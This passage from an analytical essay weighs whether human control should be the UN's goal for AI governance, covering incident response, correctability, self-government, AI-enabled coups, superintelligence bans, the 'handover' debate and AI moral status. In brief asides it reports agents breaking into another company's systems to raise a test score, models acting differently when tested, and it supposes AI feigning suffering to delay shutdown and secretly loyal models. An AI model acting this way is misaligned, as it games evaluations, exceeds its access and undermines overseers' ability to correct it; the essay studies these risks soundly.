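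If another agent got into an Australian database, its developer would stop it, since nobody else could do so in time, and would warn the Australian government the same day. A safety institute would find out how the agent got in and whether the developer's fix worked. The Scientific Panel would compare the case with others and publish what governments could learn from it. At the Global Dialogue, Australia could ask for a change to the common definition of an incident or to the standard for stopping agents, supported by other countries that had had similar incidents. A coalition could then make the new standard a condition of selling in its members' markets.

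Parts of this arrangement exist, but little connects them. Australia endorsed the Call for Control but was not among the signatories of the Paris Call on 10 November, so the warnings promised in the Paris Call might not reach it. The Panel depends on what companies choose to disclose. The UN could reduce both problems without a treaty by adopting one incident form for every country and asking developers to send the Panel a copy. A developer that refused would have to explain why it was willing to warn France but not Australia.

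The arrangement would work less well if the developer and the victim disagreed. Suppose the company wanted to restart the agent after a week and Australia thought the fix was inadequate. The institute could support Australia and the Panel could publish its doubts, but only the American government could order the company to wait.

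## Should human control be the goal at all?

A government that ordered such a company to wait would need a reason to put human judgement ahead of the machine's. Supporters of human control usually argue either that AI systems may be wrong in ways people can't yet detect, or that people may be entitled to run their own affairs even if a machine would run them better.

### Keeping the ability to correct mistakes

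The argument from correctability goes like this:

1. An AI system may have flawed aims.
2. People cannot yet tell reliably whether it does.
3. Some of its mistakes could be impossible to undo.
4. So people should keep the ability to correct it.

The argument's first step is hard to deny after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to improve a test score. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the research group MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go much further and consider superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at everything) very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The argument doesn't require this to be likely, just as people insure their houses without thinking a fire is likely.

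The second step is also true for now, since models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. But if researchers learn to read a model's aims reliably, the case for correcting it will weaken.

The third step holds only for some mistakes. A bad hotel booking is easy to fix, but nobody can recall published model weights. Gradual mistakes are the hardest to judge. If a government comes to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages, its ministers will depend less on citizens' work and have less reason to listen to them, but no single budget will look like the one to reverse. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon's attempt to model this kind of erosion, which Boudreaux worries may come without any clear, dramatic sign.

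The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that people's corrections do more good than harm, which isn't always true. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One crew received an automated instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They followed the controller's instruction, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

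A rough calculation shows when a human check is worth having. Suppose a good decision by an AI system is worth 10 points, a bad one is worth −1,000, and a blocked one is worth 0. A reviewer blocks half of the bad decisions and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. If the system makes a bad decision with probability p, the reviewer adds 500p − 0.5(1 − p) points per decision on average. If a bad decision is worth −1,000,000 points instead, the 500 becomes 500,000.

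| How often the AI errs | Reviewer's value when an error costs 1,000 | Reviewer's value when an error costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +4.5 | about +5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | about +500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | −0.5 | −0.45 |

A human reviewer is worth having until the system errs less than about once in 1,000 decisions if its errors are ordinary, or about once in a million if they are grave.

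It is hard to find out which row applies. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive decisions without an error. For one in a million, they need about three million. The tests must also resemble real use. Keeping an off switch that people rarely use takes much less work than reviewing every decision, so the switch is still justified at error rates too low to justify a reviewer.

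### The argument from self-government

Many people would object to being ruled by an AI system even if tests had left no doubt that it would make better laws than any parliament. Similarly, colonies seeking independence did not have to prove that they would run the railways better than the empire did.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently, according to Castro (2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..."

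The argument allows plenty of delegation. A parliament can let an independent central bank set interest rates without giving up self-government, because it can change the bank's mandate later. People don't lose self-government when a program routes their parcels, either.

If most people voted to let an AI system rule permanently, the handover would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. John Stuart Mill made the same objection to selling oneself into slavery, which he thought the principle of freedom could not cover. A permanent handover would also bind people who weren't born at the time of the vote.

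This argument is weaker for the many people who have little self-government to lose. Someone living under a dictator might reasonably prefer to be governed by a fair AI. Dictatorships also have seats at the UN, and if they endorse human control of AI, they will not mean control by elected governments.

### Control by whom?

An AI system that perfectly obeys one company or ruler is under human control, and it may be more dangerous for that reason. The LessWrong essay *human empowerment in an ai society* distinguishes between a few people taking power from everyone else and humans as a whole losing influence. Preventing humans as a whole from losing influence could make it easier for a few people to take power.

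In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a leader or small group seize power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient AI systems in their place would not refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces that are openly loyal to a leader, secret loyalties planted during training, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. Better technical control makes open loyalty to a leader easier to achieve.

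Developers sometimes argue that powerful AI is safest if responsible people build it first. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on Vitalik Buterin's blog, objects that this plan is in practice almost the same as an open race for supremacy, because in both cases one group decides that it is the good side and speeds up. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. These objections seem right, at least as a reason not to rely on good intentions, because every company in the race can claim to be responsible and outsiders have no good way to check.

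Governments are not obviously safer. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts after the company refused to let officials use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Both sides wanted humans to decide what the model could be used for, but they disagreed about which humans should decide.

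The best reply is that control has to be accountable, so institutional control matters as well as technical control. Developers could also train systems to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. This need not conflict with human control, because a system can refuse an order without resisting a shutdown. If a president told a military AI system to arrest the members of parliament, it could decline and still let her switch it off. She might then order engineers to retrain it until it obeyed, so retraining would need the approval of people who don't answer to her.

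### Should anyone build what nobody can control?

Some campaigners think human control is too weak a goal. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* defines the term as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It says no method exists to control such a system and calls for a ban on building one. More than 125 British lawmakers support the campaign.

Bensinger and colleagues defend this view by arguing that progress in AI will not stop at human level. They point to programs that play Go, which went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that people would be unable to stop it. They conclude that if it is built with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

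The step from "may have wrong goals" to "very likely" is the most doubtful. Models from different developers cheat at very different rates, which suggests that training can improve their behaviour, although nobody knows whether the improvement would last in far more capable systems. But the case for prohibition holds even if extinction is not the expected outcome. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance within 20 years would be a reasonable estimate to give governments. If he is even roughly right, governments should not let companies take the risk on everyone's behalf.

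In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement called for the prohibition to stay until there was scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later repeated these conditions. They match the two arguments for human control fairly closely. Scientific consensus would address the worry about undetected mistakes, and public support would address the worry about self-government.

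If human control means that people must be able to stop a system, it already prohibits building one they can't stop. The disagreement is about whether developers must prove they can control a system before they build it. The campaigners say they must, but a government could endorse human control and still let developers build first and look for a way to control the result later.

A prohibition also needs a line that officials can recognise in advance. An AI system can prove the Riemann hypothesis, as one did in 2026, and still be far less powerful than a nation. By the time a system clearly met ControlAI's definition, it would be too late to forbid it. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's reply to the Call for Control, therefore calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. This happens inside known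 companies, so a regulator could at least ask which of them are doing it and how much.

The public may want stricter limits on AI than governments do. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign by online video creators for a global slowdown, cites a poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A campaign is bound to choose a favourable poll, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned that a pause could delay new medicines.

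### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

Other critics think the goal is too strong because some decisions would be better left to AI. This became a public argument on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a view said to be common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that insisting on a human driver looks irrational or even unethical once statistics show that a machine saves more lives.

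Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future" and elsewhere called a gradual handover a terrible idea.

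Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accepted that companies may need limits on how autonomously they use AI to build the next AI.

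Not everyone believed Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and thinks other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The February remark fits Amodei's distinction if he meant tasks like driving. His 2024 essay fits less well because it describes AI systems distributing economic resources, though he presented this as only one possible future.

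The executives probably disagree less than they appear to. They all sell systems that take over more and more work, and each has a commercial reason to sound like humanity's defender. The underlying disagreement is about how much evidence there can be and whether people can change their minds, which the example of self-driving cars obscures.

Driverless cars make enough journeys for anyone to compare their accident rates with those of human drivers, and a city that regrets allowing driverless taxis can quickly take them off the road. Crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so requiring human drivers for the sake of human control could lead to many avoidable deaths.

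Governing does badly on both. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had established "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks where most of humanity would give its consent. Nobody could run three million trials before the handover, because there is only one world.

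People who keep control over AI can still choose a permanent handover later, when they know more about a decision they could not reverse. That option matters if permanent human control is unwise too, as Alexander's supporters could argue. Humans have run the world through slavery and two world wars, and a better ruler might be worth having. Waiting could delay cures for diseases, but most of AI's benefit there comes from letting it design drugs, which doesn't require letting it govern.

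The harder problem is that people may keep the right to take a task back from AI but lose the ability to do so. After ten years of letting AI schedule its operations, a hospital might still have the right to return to human schedulers but no longer employ any. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who observes that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up giving more and more of themselves to AI. Mowshowitz concludes that the only workable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligence.

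Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief that AI will inevitably displace human rule "the silent consensus" and says he despises it. His main evidence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), is that today's AI has caused much less joblessness than believers in the consensus would have predicted. That evidence shows that displacement can be slower than expected, but not that it will stop. Ball concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

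### Could control wrong an AI system?

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. If some AI systems came to have moral status, people might wrong them by confining them, changing their aims or switching them off.

*Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, by the philosopher Saad with assistance from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, responds to the UN advisory body's interim report. In a separate paper with Adam Bradley, Saad argues that developers should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration, and that avoiding both would be extremely challenging. This is difficult because a sandbox confines the system, a planted test deceives it, and retraining alters its mind without its consent, all of which would be serious wrongs if done to a person.

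No one knows whether any current system has interests. In a guide to AI welfare in the magazine AI Frontiers, Sebo treats consciousness, sentience and agency as three features that could each make something matter morally, and warns that they may not occur together in AI as they do in animals. An AI agent could therefore pursue goals skilfully without feeling anything.

Even if an AI system had moral status, people could be justified in controlling it. Health officials may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, provided the danger is real and the quarantine is no longer or harsher than necessary. By that standard, pausing a system and saving its weights would be easier to justify than deleting it, and developers would have a strong reason not to create millions of such systems.

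Giving AI systems political power would be a much bigger step than treating them decently. If every copy of a model had a vote, its developer could win an election by buying chips to run more copies. A system might also learn that complaints of suffering delay its shutdown, whether or not it suffers. Nobody can promise that AI systems would have interests of their own, or that most humans would live in comfort after losing power to them. This weakens the comparison some people draw between humanity and the old aristocracy, which lost power as industry grew and whose decline few now regret. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who certainly had interests of their own, and most aristocrats lived on in comfort.

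The objection is strongest against making control permanent. Several US states have moved to rule out legal status for AI. A UN commitment to keep AI under human control forever would settle much of that question worldwide before anyone understood it.

### A phrase that reassures without binding

According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei complained that some rivals "repeat slogans like 'human control and agency'" without doing anything different in their products. He had an interest in criticizing competitors, but the same complaint applies to governments. Most states could endorse human control without having to change anything. Worse, a minister could point to the endorsement instead of proposing a law when parliament asked for one.

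In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls at the General Assembly in September for pacing and coordination on AI, but thought the situation urgently required practical solutions.

One argument for vague goals is that they sometimes lead to binding law, though this can take decades. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding text. It became the basis for two binding treaties, which the Assembly adopted in 1966 and which took effect in 1976. Campaigners and courts have since relied on all three.

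### What else could the UN aim for?

The UN has other goals to choose from, and some have been easier to agree on. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, an American one in March on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a Chinese one in July on helping countries build AI capacity. Treaties already protect human rights, and in September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

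Suppose a city replaces its ambulance dispatchers with an AI system. Deaths from late ambulances fall from 50 a year to 40, but ambulances reach one poor district more slowly than before. The supplier runs the system from abroad, and nobody in the city can change its settings.

If the goal were safe outcomes, the city would keep the system, because ten more people survive each year. Human rights lawyers would object that the system discriminates against the poor district, and would want an explanation and a remedy even if total deaths had fallen. Someone concerned with accountability would ask who is held responsible when a patient dies waiting, while an advocate of fair access would ask why the next city can't afford the system. If the goal were human control, the city's officials would have to be able to adjust or suspend the system, though they might look at the figures and leave it running.

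For frontier AI, the goals compare like this:

| Goal | Where it agrees with human control | Where it would demand something different |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outcomes | Testing before release, and a shutdown that works | Removing the human wherever she makes results worse |
| Human rights | A person who can review and reverse a decision | Forbidding some uses, such as mass surveillance, even under full human control |
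| Accountability | Records of who decided what | Compensation after the harm, even if nobody could have stopped it |
| Fair access | Outside help for countries that can't test models themselves | Wider sharing of models, which can make them harder to stop |

These goals overlap a great deal. Incident reports and independent tests would serve all of them, so governments could start on both without agreeing on which goal comes first.

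The closest alternative to human control as a goal is safe outcomes. It is the better goal for tasks such as driving, where passengers mainly want to arrive safely. But it fails where nobody can measure the outcome in time, and because it doesn't require self-government, a benevolent machine dictatorship with a good safety record would satisfy it.

Accountability has the opposite problem, since it comes after the harm. Being able to sue a developer is valuable after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and the prospect of damages makes developers more careful beforehand. But lawsuits are little use against a harm too large for any company to pay for, or one that leaves no working courts.

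Fair access is the goal most likely to conflict with control. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes the instinct that something so important to prosperity should belong to all humanity, rather than to a small group in one country that decides who will be a second-class citizen. Many developing countries would agree. Publishing a model's weights is the quickest way to share it, but doing so is also the surest way to lose the ability to stop it. Providing access through a service avoids this problem, but it lets whoever runs the service cut a country off.

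Boudreaux told RAND that people need agency to choose any of their other values and act on them. This is the best reason to put control alongside the other goals, even where those seem more urgent. If the ambulance system began to fail and the city couldn't change it, the city would lose the safety it had gained and any chance of treating the poor district fairly. But officials with full control could still decide to leave the poor district waiting, and only the commitment to human rights would prohibit that.
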